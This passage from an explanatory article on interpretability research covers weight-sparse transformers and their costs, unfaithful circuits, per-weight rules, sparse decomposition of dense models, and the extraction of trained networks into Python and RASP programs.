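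Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. Longer lists lower this average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10. As the researchers had predicted from this, the complete model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment also made it close a simple list with too many. Long lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability too.

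### What sparsity costs

In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights improved both. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger, and so harder to read.

Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units designed for such blocks, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from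 November 2026, reports that both problems remain.

### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment with simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but Drori found that a circuit can be small and readable without matching what the model does.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes.

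Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In every example used to search for circuits, the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Many of the circuits got nearly all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

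Drori blames the method used to find circuits and does not conclude that sparse training is at fault. Drori set switched-off nodes to zero, and suspects that using their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have given more faithful circuits. But the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. A commenter pointed out that a search that switches off many nodes at once can switch off important ones whose effects happen to cancel out, and suggested switching off random or deliberately unhelpful combinations instead.

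Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule counted only if it reliably accounted for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect on new text.

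| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on stories by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

One weight in the story model, for example, mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted". Sparsity helped, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does.

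### Links to dense models

Researchers have tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones, which take much less compute to run. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's representation of an opening quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, affecting whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

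Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model and replace a table of weights W with the product of two sparse tables:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with few inputs and outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 Small this way, then retrained the nonzero entries. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44. A model they had trained to be sparse from the start, with equally many nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 and needed 140 times as much text.

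This removes much of the drawback, but there is less evidence on readability. The sparse tables had about a third as many nonzero entries as the originals, whereas Gao and colleagues got down to one in 1,000. In the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one table.

A related approach limits the number of active neurons rather than the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. A language model described 100 of the neurons from examples, then used its descriptions to predict when those neurons would be active. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The researchers estimate that the number of active neurons can be reduced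 from 64 to 8 without losing accuracy if the layers are made about 2.3 times as wide.

Dense models may also be less tangled than this work assumes. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its MLP neurons as with the components from sparse autoencoders.

### Turning trained networks into Python

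Another way to help the reader is to automate the reading. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented a method called MIPS that turns small trained networks into Python programs. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state, a short list of numbers that serves as memory, from each item to the next. The method has four steps:

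1. Search for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. Rewrite its weights in a standard form that leaves its behaviour unchanged.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits.
4. Find short formulas for how the labels change, and write them out as Python.

The second step is necessary because even the smallest networks have weights that look random. Many sets of weights produce the same behaviour, and training arrives at an arbitrary one. For the task of adding up the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step has five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and it updates them with rules such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. The program extracted with the second step gives the same answers, but its variables hold the last five numbers and it adds them up.

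MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS rediscovered carrying in its program for adding binary numbers, and Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program works for numbers of any length.

All 62 networks did their tasks perfectly, so neither accuracy nor small size was enough to make a network readable by this method. The method failed in two main ways. In some networks, the hidden states were close to a regular grid, but noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong entries in the table of labels. The automatic search could not find the formula from such a table, though a person still could. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities that do not form clusters, as when the task was to find the most frequent number so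 far.

MIPS also recovered running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8, although people have worked out how other networks add modulo much larger numbers. Its failures therefore reflect the limits of the tool as much as the properties of the networks.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of extraction to small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. Huang and colleagues first translate the network into an equivalent RASP program, which is usually far too long to read. They then remove the parts that make little difference and replace learned tables with simple operations, such as "find the same token". They accept the program if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs.

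The method often produced short programs for networks that also succeeded on longer inputs than those in training, but it did not work for networks that failed on longer inputs. This supports the idea that general solutions are readable, but the translation relies on a simplification that tends to hold in networks that generalize. Swaroop had found readable structure in networks that failed, so unsuccessful extraction is weak evidence that a network has no readable structure.

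*Weights to Code* (2026) puts the constraint into the network itself and extracts programs from a restricted design called the Discrete Transformer.

### Few weights and small weights

Weight decay and sparsity are both simplicity pressures, but they favour different solutions. A neuron could read a concept from one channel with a weight of 1, or from two channels with weights of about 0.71 each.

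| Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute sizes | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

Weight decay treats the two arrangements equally, while a limit on connections favours the first. The second is the first rotated by 45°, like the rotation that left neither neuron standing for the cat or the car alone. Weight decay by itself therefore doesn't push a network to line its concepts up with single channels, but sparsity does. Michaud and colleagues saw a similar effect with a small penalty on absolute sizes, which sometimes aligned the grid of hidden states with the individual numbers in them and made the grid easier to decode.

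But training a network to have few connections may also keep it from learning some algorithms, as a penalty on the absolute sizes of weights did with Nanda and colleagues' network. Readers would also still need a codebook to understand a sparse network. Relabelling the numbers in an addition table doesn't change how many connections a network needs, so a sparse network trained on the relabelled table would still look scrambled.

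The largest weights are also not always the ones that matter most. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, examined virtual weights, which are the combined connections between parts of a transformer. It found helpful and harmful ones at every size, and removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01. Keeping only the largest weights of a trained dense model may therefore discard useful ones, whereas Gao and colleagues' models could adapt to having few connections as they trained.

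### Transparent learners in a complicated world

Even a learner with a transparent design may become opaque as it learns. *Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a short, elegant learning program would eventually fill up with content that looks like noise. It cites a theorem by Shane Legg that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. It adds that perfectly compressed data looks random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. By this argument, pushing a network towards shorter descriptions could eventually make it less readable.

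A commenter on the essay asked whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would be in the program's source code. If so, the code would have to contain countless other facts and would be impossible to survey. If not, the program would have to learn them, and a simple learning procedure does not make what it learns readable, as was already clear from GPT-3.

The sparse transformers have this problem too. In a comment on the forum post that announced them, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and accept that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

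One reply is that people can use readable parts without reading the whole. Leo Gao's *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of full understanding. A commenter on the essay objected that no person could hold all the detail an AI system learns about the world, and considered the weaker goal of being able to answer any specific question about the system given enough time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from full reverse engineering towards methods it can test on practical problems (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one only on a narrow, important subject such as deception.

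The bracket circuit supports this reply, because an account of a few nodes correctly predicted new mistakes by the whole model. Drori's circuits show that such predictions are needed, because a readable account can still describe a rule the model doesn't follow. Reading part of a network can be enough to show that it contains a mechanism for deception, but ruling one out would require explaining everything else in the network.
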